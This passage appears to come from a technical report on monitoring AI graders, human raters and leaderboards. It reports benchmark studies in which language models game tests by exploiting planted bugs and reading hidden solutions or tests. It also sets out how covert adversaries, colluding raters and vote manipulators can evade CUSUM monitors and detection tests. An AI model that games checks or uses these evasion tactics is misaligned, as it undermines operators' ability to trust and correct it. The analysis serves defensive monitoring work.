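The 12 models exploited the planted bug in 35% of trials on average, but edited the opponent's input in only 4%. How often a model used one exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used another. GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden solution or touched the opponent's files, but it exploited the bug in 40% of trials. GLM-5.1 opened the hidden solution in 10% of trials and read the opponent's instructions in 60%.

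Models cheated more when the games were harder, so harder requests from users could increase gaming even if the model stayed the same. In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again. A monitor should therefore count such a run as one observation, not ten.

In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni's paper *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and installed software that recorded any access to those files. Each model attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, four of which appear here.

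| Model | No warning | Told to avoid exploits | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Each percentage is the share of attempts in which the model accessed a planted file. The percentages don't measure *q*, and not every access was an attempt to deceive. A notice in the folder described the files but did not forbid reading them, and in one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests. The second column is the most useful for operators because they can tell a model not to cheat but can't name exploits they don't know about.

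These rates are lower bounds on gaming because the software records only access to the planted files. A model that exploits a different weakness in the tests counts as honest. A specific warning may stop only the behaviour it names. For example, when told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one attempt that running the files might still be allowed.

The models rank differently on other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the task's specification, the four models other than Gemini cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low cheating rate on one kind of exploit is therefore weak evidence about the rate on others.

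Operators can run the same planted tasks on each new version of a graded system and audit more answers if the system exploits the grader more often. With 89 tasks, an exploit rate of 16% has a standard error of about four points, so only an increase of about 12 points between versions would be clearly distinguishable from noise. Even a rate of 0% on 89 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.3%, at 95% confidence.

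### How far gaming can move a score

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of cheating can change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR said neither figure was robust.

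The second figure is at least 24 times the first, but a modest amount of cheating can produce a gap that large. Suppose a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles. If counting cheating as success raises the success rate by 23 points at every length, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time rises by 4.6 doublings, or a factor of 24.

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what the model can do, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats the exploit as the skill the task was meant to measure. The score that counts cheating as failure could still be too high if some cheating went undetected. When gaming is common, operators should report both scores and the share of attempts in which they found cheating.

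## Monitoring human raters and panels of graders

The audits in the running example are only as reliable as the people who carry them out. Human raters can become careless, cheat or work for an adversary. Operators can monitor their verdicts with the same tests they use for automated graders, but raters can also copy each other's answers, and on many tasks they can disagree for good reasons.

### Items with known answers

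Operators can test human raters, as they can automated graders, by planting items whose correct verdict they know. Suppose a rater checks 200 answers a day, ten of them planted, and a careful rater gets 5% of planted items wrong. If the error rate rises to 15%, a CUSUM (the running sum of evidence that never falls below zero) with the earlier threshold of 10.5 needs about 140 planted items, or 14 days, to detect the change. A rater who starts clicking at random gets half of them wrong, and a CUSUM tuned to that rate needs about 13 items, or a little over a day.

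The check items must include enough wrong answers. If only 5% of them are wrong, as in the stream of accepted answers, a rater who passes everything without reading has an error rate of 5% and looks just like a careful one. The same rater fails half of the checks if half of the items are wrong.

Raters who collude can defeat checks that use items with known answers by sharing a list of those items. Suppose the list covers 80% of the known items and a careless rater gets 15% of the others wrong. The rater's error rate on all known items is then 3%, lower than a careful rater's. Frequently replacing the items makes such a list less useful, but it doesn't help against a shared bias. If both the raters and the person who wrote the known answers tend to pass confident, well-formatted mistakes, the checks will count those grades as correct.

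### Inferring the truth and the raters' errors together

Operators often don't know the correct answers, but they may have several raters' verdicts on each item. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and each rater's error rates from these verdicts alone. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, call it foundational to many later methods.

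The method starts with a guess at each item's correct label, such as the majority verdict. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each label when a given label is correct. It then recalculates the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the estimated rates amount to each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

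A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose raters A, B and C are equally likely to err on right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent. Let *g* be the rate at which two raters agree minus the rate at which they disagree, and let *c* be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1. Then *g* for any pair is the product of their two values of *c*, so

*c*_A = √(*g*_AB × *g*_AC / *g*_BC).

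If A agrees with each of B and C on 68% of items, and B and C agree with each other on 58%, the values of *g* are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. This gives *c*_A = 0.9, so A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and C.

Now suppose C copies B. Both are still right 70% of the time and each agrees with A on 68% of items, but they agree with each other on every item. The formula now gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 68% for A. The full Dawid–Skene method would also rate the two colluding raters as perfect and attribute their disagreements with A, the only good rater, to errors by A, because it too assumes that raters err independently given the correct answer.

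Even without collusion, this method misses errors that come from a bias the raters share, as does comparing two graders. It also can't distinguish a panel that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong, because changing the sign of every *c* leaves each product the same. Operators therefore have to assume that most raters do better than chance.

Independent audits of ten items on which A disagrees with B and C would usually expose the copying, because A is right on 89% of such items, whereas the mistaken estimate implies that A is always wrong. These audits would not reveal a bias that all three raters share, so operators also need to audit some items on which all three agree.

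### Votes on a public leaderboard

Anonymous voters are harder to check. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Two studies examined how an adversary could manipulate the ranking, given how the site worked in late 2024 and early 2025.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used a public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models. They replaced some of the votes with votes for a chosen model and recalculated the ranking. With 10% of votes replaced this way, one model rose from 21st to 17th and another from 36th to 29th. A third rose by 9 or 11 places, because the ranks and the shifts printed in the results disagree. When 10% of votes were random instead, one model rose five places, another fell five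 and the third did not move.

The site had collected about two million votes by October 2024, so a tenth would have been about 200,000, which is a lot for one adversary. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (January 2025) gives a better idea of the effort required. Its simulations used 1.67 million real votes and added adversarial ones until the target model reached the desired rank.

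The attacker first has to identify which model wrote each answer. A simple classifier based on word counts could identify a target model with more than 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. Moving a top-five model by one place then took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. But the target appeared in few comparisons, so casting those 3,127 votes required 206,000 prompts. Without defences, the main expense was building the classifier, which cost at most $440.

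The researchers worked with the site's developers on ways to detect such users. Their first test assumes the site knows how honest users vote. For each vote, the site calculates the probability that an honest user would have made the same choice, then multiplies these probabilities. It then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes. If fewer than 1% of them have a product as low as the real user's, the site flags that user.

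This test detected attackers who always voted for the target and chose at random between other models. Attackers who used the public ranking to vote plausibly between the other models easily avoided detection. The test also assumes that a user's votes are independent. Its 1% error rate applies to each user, so testing each of the 477,322 users in the data once would have flagged almost 4,800 even if all of them had been honest.

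Another weakness of the test is that it flags only improbable votes. If honest users prefer the target in 70% of its comparisons, an attacker who always votes for it makes the more probable choice each time and looks less suspicious than an honest user. A likelihood ratio comparing "always votes for this model" with honest voting would catch the attacker, because each vote for the target multiplies the ratio by 1/0.7. The ratio exceeds 100 after 13 such votes. If the site doesn't know the target and starts the ratio at 1/157 for each of the 157 models it hosted at the time, it takes 28 votes to exceed 100.

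The researchers proposed adding random noise to the published ratings to detect attackers who imitate the public ranking. An attacker who copies the noisy ratings will vote slightly differently from honest users, and the site can compare the two patterns with a likelihood ratio. Suppose honest users prefer one model to another 60% of the time, but the published ratings imply 50%. Each vote on such a pair gives about 0.02 nats of evidence, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 takes about 225 votes.

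In the study's experiments, more noise made attackers easier to detect but also changed the published order of the models. The test assumes that attackers vote according to the noisy ratings. Attackers could avoid detection by estimating the real ratings from other sources or by spreading their votes over many accounts. Someone who needs 903 votes to raise a model from third to second could cast no more than 100 from each of ten accounts, too few for the test to detect in this example. Limiting the number of prompts per account is more effective, because 903 votes require about 60,000 prompts. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need about 600 accounts.

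In January 2025 the site's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how often users could vote, screened for bots and looked for unusual users, and were adding login. Zhao, Rush and Goyal had shown in October 2024 that the bot checks were weak by using a program to submit 100 prompts and votes. They voted for a tie each time to avoid affecting the ranking.

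### Honest raters who disagree

Tests that look for unusual raters can also remove people with unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues studied this with two datasets that still contained known spammers' answers. In the first, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful. In the second, 207 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, answered 16 questions about their working experiences, and 40 of them were spammers.

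One study scored each rater with three common methods, then removed the lowest-scoring raters. The first method measured agreement with other raters, the second also allowed for ambiguous items, and the third, MACE, estimated how likely each rater was to give the true answer. On the first dataset, agreement and MACE separated spammers from honest raters best when only 2% to 4% of the raters were removed. On the second, no method ever classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

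Removing more raters moved the average rating of those who remained away from the average of all the honest raters, and usually narrowed the range of opinion. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on this kind of evidence, even though 15% and 19% of the raters in their datasets were spammers.

The methods failed partly because they were designed for spammers who answer at random. Most real spammers answered in much the same pattern as honest raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. When the researchers added artificial spammers who always chose the most common answer, the agreement score did not detect them, because such a rater agrees with many others. MACE identified all of them in the first dataset but did badly in the second.

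This evidence comes from only two datasets, and other people had decided who counted as a spammer. Both tasks also asked for opinions. When auditors disagree about whether a calculation is correct, operators can check it again and may find that the dissenter was right. Disagreement is still a useful reason to look at a rater's work, but operators should base removal on errors on unambiguous items with known answers, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, or on other signs such as implausibly short working times.

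### Whether raters stay consistent

If raters rarely changed, operators could test them once and then stop checking. The best evidence that raters rarely change comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which examined about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers spent between three and nine months describing images, writing questions and answers about them, or checking other workers' answers.

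Among workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy hardly changed from the start of their work to the end.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

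A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. A checking task contained 50 verdicts, so five tasks could provide 250. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, raising the standard for accepting work did not make people work more carefully, but those who fell below it tended to leave. Hata and colleagues concluded that a requester can use fewer known-answer checks once it has identified good workers.

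That conclusion is not strict enough for monitoring. A change of three percentage points is small for a worker who is wrong 12% of the time, but it would raise an auditor's error rate from 5% to 8%. Even the small average decline in the image task increased the error rate by about 60%, from 2.1% to 3.4%. The averages also hide larger changes in a few people, and an adversary needs only one account. The study measured accuracy mainly by comparing workers with the majority of other workers, so it could not detect a decline that most of them shared.

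These data also predate language models that can do the same tasks, so raters may no longer be as consistent. A rater's work can change overnight if they begin pasting items into a chatbot, and their first five tasks would then be a poor predictor of their later work. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will share its errors. The Dawid–Skene method could then favour them over a careful person who works alone, as it favoured B and C over A. Operators who want to check reliable raters less often should therefore keep a low rate of known-answer items and feed the results into a CUSUM.

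### Estimating reliability and preferences together

Many raters compare two answers instead of marking one as right or wrong. Two methods from 2026 estimate how good the compared items are and how reliable each rater is at the same time. Both give each item a score *r* and each rater a reliability *β*, and set the probability that the rater prefers item *i* to item *j* at

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))).

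If the better item's score is 2 points higher, a rater with *β* = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, one with *β* = 0 chooses at random, and one with *β* = −1 chooses it 12% of the time. A consistently hostile rater is therefore as informative as an honest one, as long as the method reverses the hostile rater's answers.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested their version on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. The ages were known, so the researchers could check the results. Their method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model that treats all workers as equally reliable. The gain may be small because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed known-answer checks.

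Adding artificial spammers, including raters who answered at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers, made the difference much larger. With spammers making up as much as 44% of the workers, the paper's method and two similar ones remained the best, while models that ignored rater reliability got substantially worse. On a smaller set of reading-difficulty comparisons, an older method from 2013 did slightly better than the paper's.

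In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), the scores come from a reward model used to train simulated robots. As in the Dawid–Skene method, there is an ambiguity: reversing every score and every reliability leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting every score at zero and giving every rater the same positive initial reliability, so that the majority determines the direction of the first update.

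This method works only if reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one hostile one, but failed in all 200 when those numbers were reversed. When it started from large random scores instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority. The raters were all simulated, and real adversaries may be less predictable.

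A hostile rater who reversed only some answers received a reliability near zero rather than below zero. A rater who was honest for six months and hostile for the next six would probably also receive a reliability near zero, because both methods give each rater a single reliability. To detect the switch, operators need to estimate reliability separately on recent work or run a CUSUM for each rater.

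### Panels with a hostile member

An operator may also ask several auditors, human or automated, to watch the same grader. This differs from monitoring a pool of separate graders with a limit on false discoveries, because the auditors are all looking for the same change.

Suppose five auditors share the 100 daily audits, each checking a different random sample of 20 accepted answers. If all five are honest, the operators can feed every result into one CUSUM, which takes about a day and a half to detect a rise from 5% to 15% in *q*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

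Under this arrangement, a single hostile auditor can cause a false alarm on the first day by reporting an error every time. While the grader is healthy, each round of five audits adds 1.10 to the sum from the hostile auditor and subtracts an average of only 0.20 from the four honest ones together, for an average net gain of 0.90. The sum reaches the alarm threshold of 10.5 after about 12 rounds.

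Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To keep false alarms a year apart under this attack, the operators would have to set it at about 6,500. The hostile auditor could then report no errors once the grader failed, and detection would take more than five years. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, prove that one hostile member can have this effect in a similar model. ("Byzantine" members may behave in any way.) Under attack, the delay grows in proportion to the average run length rather than its logarithm.

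A rule called the second alarm restores logarithmic growth in detection delay. Each member runs a separate CUSUM, and the operators act only when a second member raises an alarm. If at most one member is hostile, at least one honest member must have raised an alarm by then. This holds whatever the hostile member does, even if it changes its behaviour over time.

This lengthens the delay, because evidence from different auditors is no longer added together. In the example, keeping false alarms at least a year apart requires a threshold of about 10.3 for each auditor. If the hostile auditor raises no alarm, the second honest alarm comes five or six days after the grader fails.

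*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) extends the rule to panels with up to *M* hostile members by having the operators wait for *M* + 1 alarms. It also studies two other rules. One is a voting rule, which requires several members' sums to be above a threshold at the same moment. If four of the five auditors must agree and one is hostile, a false alarm requires three honest auditors to have high sums at once. That is so unlikely that the threshold can fall from 10.3 to about 3.7.

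The other rule, Low-Sum-CUSUM, adds up only the auditors' lowest sums, in this case four of the five. A hostile auditor who constantly reports errors has the highest sum, so the rule leaves that sum out. One who never reports errors has a sum of zero, which adds nothing to the total but can't cancel the others' evidence.

When false alarms are extremely rare, Low-Sum-CUSUM is three times as fast as the second alarm for a panel like this one, but at one false alarm a year the gain is much smaller. With a cautious threshold, the delay is about four and a half days. However, Fellouris and colleagues prove that the second alarm is the fastest of the three rules for a panel of three with one possible hostile member.

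With a large panel, operators can recover some of the lost speed by grouping the auditors. For example, they can split nine auditors into three groups of three, run one combined CUSUM per group, and act when two groups raise an alarm. One hostile auditor can corrupt only one group. If the change affects every honest auditor, the detection delay is about a third of the delay with nine separate CUSUMs, again in the limit of rare false alarms.

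All these rules work only if more than *M* honest members see the change. Otherwise the operators can't distinguish *M* honest members who have found a real problem from *M* hostile ones who have invented one. If only one of the five auditors checks code and the grader fails only on code, a second auditor may never raise an alarm. Each auditor should therefore receive a random sample of all the work.

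The rules also assume that honest members' results are independent. If all five auditors check the same answers, an unlucky sample raises all the honest sums together. For pass-or-fail audits, operators can instead have several auditors check each answer and feed the majority verdict into a single CUSUM. With three auditors per answer, one hostile member can't change the majority verdict if the other two are right. The 100 daily verdicts then cover only 33 answers, and detection takes about four days. This is slightly faster than the second alarm, but it requires honest auditors who are almost always right and don't make the same mistakes.

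### When the number of hostile members is unknown

Bayraktar and Lai show that the operators need only an upper limit on the number of hostile members, provided that the limit is less than half of the panel. A rule designed for two hostile members still works if there is only one or none, but it is slower than necessary. The table gives approximate worst-case delays for the panel of five, with the same total of 100 audits a day and false alarms at least a year apart.

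| Hostile members allowed for | Separate samples | Majority verdict on shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 days (combined CUSUM) | Not needed |
| 1 | 5 to 6 days (second alarm) | 4 days (three auditors per answer) |
| 2 | About 10 days (third alarm) | 7 days (five auditors per answer) |

No rule in the table works if three of the five auditors are hostile. If the rule requires three alarms, they can block it by staying silent, because only two honest auditors remain. If it requires two, they can raise a false alarm whenever they like. Everitt and colleagues' result on corrupted rewards also requires a majority of the observations to be sound. Operators who can't rule out that half or more of the panel is hostile need evidence from outside it, such as a few audits by someone they trust.

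The limit on faulty members should include those who might fail together, even if none is malicious. If three of the five auditors are versions of the same language model, or people who paste the answers into the same chatbot, a rule that tolerates two hostile members does not protect against errors that all three share.

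## Detection when the adversary knows the monitoring rule

The detection delays given above assume that the change does not depend on the monitor. But an adversary may know the rule, its threshold and even the current CUSUM value, and may limit the errors to avoid an alarm. The detection rate is then a poor measure of a monitor. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that an adversary who always stays below the threshold has a detection rate of 0%, wherever the threshold is set. They propose judging a monitor by the most harm an undetected adversary can do per unit of time, compared with the expected time between false alarms. In the running example, harm is the number of wrong answers accepted per day beyond the usual 500.

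### What a silent CUSUM proves

The CUSUM value is never lower than the summed log likelihood ratio of any window of audits ending at that moment. If a CUSUM with a threshold of 10.5 has raised no alarm, every window must therefore have a sum below 10.5. A window of *n* audits with *k* false accepts has a sum of 1.099*k* − 0.111(*n* − *k*), so

*k* < 8.7 + 0.092*n*.

A run of 1,000 audits can include at most 100 false accepts, compared with the 50 expected from a healthy grader. A year of 36,500 audits can include at most 3,364, compared with 1,825. The 8.7 matters less as the window gets longer, so in the long run the audited error rate can't stay above about 9.2%.

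This limit holds whether the errors come in bursts, increase slowly or depend on the results of earlier audits. It applies to unaudited answers only if the adversary can't tell which verdicts will be audited. Even then, sampling error remains. If 11.7% of the answers accepted over ten days were wrong, 1,000 random audits would find 100 errors or fewer about 5% of the time.

An error rate of 9.2% adds about 420 wrong answers a day, so the absence of an alarm is weak reassurance on its own. An adversary can't count on causing that many without an alarm, because chance determines which errors the audits find. At a steady 9.2%, the alarm comes after about 1,000 audits on average. Smaller rises can add more wrong answers before an alarm, because this CUSUM is tuned to a rate of 15%. A steady rate of 7% would last about 130 days before the alarm and add some 26,000 wrong answers.

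The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence when the rule has no memory of earlier audits. If the alarm goes off only when 100 daily audits find at least 13 errors, they can find 12 every day without triggering it, which corresponds to 700 extra wrong answers a day across the whole stream. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives similar limits for industrial sensors. The limit for CUSUM is tighter if the amount it subtracts at each step is smaller than the threshold of the memoryless test.

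Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage in a working water-treatment testbed. A CUSUM test that raised one false alarm about every 170 minutes kept undetected attacks from making a tank overflow. A memoryless test could do this only with a threshold so low that it raised many false alarms.

### How much harm a covert adversary can do

The usual theory of change detection assumes that the size of the change stays fixed as operators make false alarms rarer. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) instead let the adversary choose a smaller change when the limit on false alarms is stricter. They call the adversary covert if the delay grows in proportion to the average time between false alarms.

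Their analysis uses exact formulas for a CUSUM that observes a continuous signal. If *A* is the average run length, *I* the information per unit of time and *h* the threshold, then

*A* × *I* = e^*h* − *h* − 1

delay × *I* = e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1.

When *h* is large, *A* grows exponentially with *h* but the delay grows only linearly, so the delay follows the usual rule of growing with the logarithm of *A*. When *h* is close to zero, both right-hand sides are close to *h*²/2. The delay is then almost as long as *A*, so the alarm comes hardly sooner after a real change than it would by chance.

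An adversary who makes almost no change does almost no harm. Ramtin and colleagues measure harm as the size of the change multiplied by the delay. Information is proportional to the square of the change, so the delay can become proportional to *A* only when the change shrinks to about 1/√*A*. Harm is greatest near that size, where it grows in proportion to √*A*.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the same scaling holds for separate observations. Their conditions cover data with a finite number of possible values, such as audit results that mark an answer right or wrong.

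Applied to the running example, these formulas give the approximate harm before the alarm.

| Average time between false alarms | Extra wrong answers, rise to 15% | Extra wrong answers, most harmful steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 580 | 930 |
| 1 year | 930 | 3,200 |
| 10 years | 1,300 | 10,000 |
| 100 years | 1,600 | 32,000 |

With one false alarm a year, the most harmful steady rise is only about 0.4 percentage points, and it lasts about 80 days on average. These figures are optimistic for the operators, because they assume a CUSUM tuned to the exact rise the adversary chooses. Operators who don't know the rise will do worse, as with the 26,000 extra wrong answers at a steady 7%.

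### Choosing between false alarms and harm

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 330 wrong answers before the alarm if *q* jumps to 15%, but it roughly triples the harm a covert adversary can do. Operators who expect a covert adversary should therefore accept more frequent false alarms.

The earlier cost calculation can show how many. For the most harmful steady rise, the grader accepts about 17√*A* extra wrong answers before the alarm. If a false alarm does as much harm as *f* wrong answers and compromise has probability *p* per audit, the cost per audit is about

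*f*/*A* + *p* × 17√*A*,

which is lowest when *A* = (*f*/(8.4*p*))^(2/3).

For *f* = 500 and one compromise in 1,000 days, the best setting is one false alarm every 11 months, and only about a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. For a sudden rise to 15%, the best setting was about one false alarm every ten years.

Quadrupling the number of audits halves the harm from the most harmful rise if the time between false alarms is held fixed.

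### Running several detectors

Operators can limit small rises in the error rate more tightly by using the average of four e-detectors described earlier, tuned to error rates of 7%, 10%, 15% and 30%. If the average has not raised an alarm, every detector is below 146,000, which has a natural log of 11.9. The table shows the most false accepts that can occur without an alarm.

| Consecutive audits | Expected from a healthy grader | One CUSUM tuned to 15% | Average of four detectors |
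|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 928 | 627 |
| 36,500 | 1,825 | 3,364 | 2,204 |

The average allows slightly more errors on a single day, but over a year it cuts the permitted excess by three quarters. Most of this improvement comes from the detector tuned to 7%, which lowers the long-run limit from 9.2% to 5.9%.

That still leaves up to 95 extra wrong answers a day, and the permitted total grows in proportion to time. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a monitor can limit cumulative excess harm to roughly the square root of the number of episodes, whatever the adversary does. The monitor does this by mixing over many possible error rates and permanently withdrawing trust at its first alarm.

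### Keeping audits unpredictable

All these limits fail for answers that the adversary knows nobody will audit. Election officials face the same problem when they check computer counts against paper ballots. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) states its guarantee as a game in which the adversary can inspect the paper ballots and choose the votes in the electronic record. The auditor's advantage is that the adversary can't predict the sample.

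The timing of the draw therefore matters. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends that officials commit in advance to a method for selecting ballots but generate its random seed, for example with dice, only after processing the batch. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) likewise requires them to publish the vote records before choosing the seed. Anyone can then check the selection using the seed, which nobody could have known while there was still time to change the records.

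Grader operators can do the same by storing the day's answers and verdicts in an unalterable form before drawing the audit sample. If some answers need an immediate audit, each answer should have an independent 1% chance of selection. With a fixed quota of 100, an adversary who saw the hundredth audit would know that no more answers would be audited that day. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) proposes independent selection for ballots. It also warns that only observers can confirm that auditors examined the right ballots, because the seed can't prove this afterwards. For graders, a second person can check that the audited answers match the draw.

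### Continuing to audit after approval

A CUSUM that has raised no alarm limits only the errors made while audits were running. If operators approve a grader after 1,000 good audits and then stop auditing, an adversary who behaved normally until then can cause any number of errors afterward, however long or strict the approval test was.

Operators can reduce the audit rate after approval, though this weakens detection. With ten audits a day instead of 100, the long-run limit is still 9.2%, but each audited answer represents 1,000 accepted answers instead of 100. The formula's allowance of 8.7 errors then corresponds to about 8,700 wrong answers instead of 870, and detecting a rise to 15% takes two weeks instead of a day and a half. Audits should still be selected at random, and the rate should never fall to zero.

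### Protecting the healthy baseline

Frequently updating the estimate of the healthy error rate can hide a gradual change, and an adversary can make this worse. Suppose the CUSUM is always set to detect a tripling of the healthy rate, and operators re-estimate that rate after each long period without an alarm. In the worst case, the highest error rate consistent with no alarm rises from 9.2% to 17% after one update and 33% after two.

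*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this problem for a detector that flags any item too far from the average of earlier ones. If the average covers only a fixed number of recent items, an adversary who supplies the data can move it as far as they like, and the number of items needed grows only in proportion to the distance. If the adversary supplies at most a share *ν* of the data, the shift can't exceed about *ν*/(1 − *ν*) times the distance at which the detector flags an item, or about a ninth of that distance for a share of 10%. This limit offers little protection when an adversary controls the grader, because every later audit result then reflects the adversary's choices.

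Some monitors update their baseline continuously. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) describes one that updates it after every observation, so it can start without a large reference sample. This is convenient in a factory but risky where an adversary can influence the observations.

A fixed, thoroughly checked baseline is safer, but it is still an estimate. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) shows how to allow for this estimation error by resampling the baseline data. In the running example, 2,000 baseline audits would place a true rate of 5% between about 4% and 6%. Using 6% as the healthy rate raises the long-run limit from 9.2% to 9.9% and adds about 50 audits to the delay for a rise to 15%. These are small drawbacks compared with a baseline that the adversary can move. If the work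 changes and the old baseline no longer applies, operators should check a new reference period just as thoroughly rather than adopt the latest audit results.

The audit results need protection too. In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (2021), Li and Yu show that whether a change is detectable at all depends on the share of data an adversary can corrupt. Suppose a healthy grader has a 5% error rate, a compromised one has a 15% error rate, and an adversary can replace a random share *ε* of the audit results. The healthy grader's measured error rate can then be as high as 0.05(1 − *ε*) + *ε*, and the compromised grader's can be as low as 0.15(1 − *ε*). These rates meet when *ε* is about 9%. At or above that share, no monitor can reliably distinguish the two graders from the audit results, however many audits it uses. If the error rate rises only from 5% to 6%, corrupting 1% of the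 results is enough to hide the change.

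## What to do after an alarm

An alarm means recent audit results fit a compromised grader better than a healthy one. The alarm may still be false, and it doesn't show what changed or when. Operators have to confirm the alarm, find the cause, choose which past verdicts to recheck, and then decide whether to keep the grader.

Operators can confirm a large failure quickly. Suppose 27% of alarms are genuine, as in the earlier example with one compromise in 1,000 days and one false alarm a year. The operators audit another 100 recently accepted answers. If they find 15 errors, the probability that the grader is compromised rises to 99.8%, and if they find five, it falls to 0.2%. They should choose answers that were accepted before the alarm, because an adversary who learns of the alarm can't change stored verdicts. Confirming a rise in the error rate to 6% would take thousands of audits.

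While operators check the alarm, they can pause the uses of the grader that are hardest to undo. Training on the grader's verdicts should stop first, since the effects stay in the model's weights. A dashboard can keep running with a warning.

### Telling a changed grader from a changed product

Li studied this problem for a chat product whose main monitor relies on a judge model. The monitor raises an alarm when the judge's scores fall, so it can't distinguish a worse product from a stricter judge.

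Li's solution is a second e-process that uses only the anchor set. After every fifth live item, the current judge scores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. The e-process tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label, and compares it with the original judge's average gap over the whole set. Assistant responses have five scoring criteria, and the gap can move up or down on each, so Li runs ten bettors. An alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100 times its starting money, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

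Only a change in the judge can move this gap, because the anchors and their labels are fixed.

A rule then combines the two alarm times using a **guard window**, a waiting period after the main alarm. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or during the window, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If no anchor alarm has come by the end of the window, it attributes the change to the product.

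The rule limits the chance of only one of the two possible mistakes. When only the product has changed, the chance of attributing the change to the judge is at most 10%, whatever the length of the window, because this requires a false anchor alarm. The rule sets no fixed limit on the opposite mistake, which happens when the judge has changed but the main alarm comes before the anchor alarm by more than the window. More anchors, more frequent rescoring or a longer window make this less likely. A more powerful main monitor makes it more likely, because it reacts sooner to the judge's altered scores.

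### How well the rule worked

Li tested the rule on assistant responses and on summaries, with 60 runs per condition. Each run had 1,200 items, and the change came at item 300. The first change was the silent version change described earlier, to a more lenient Gemini model. The anchors revealed it in 60 of 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries, after a median of about 500 and 555 items. (The comparison with a z-test described earlier gives 97% for assistant responses, or 58 runs. The other two alarms probably came before the change.)

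The rule never attributed the version change to the product, but this was an easy test because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises scores.

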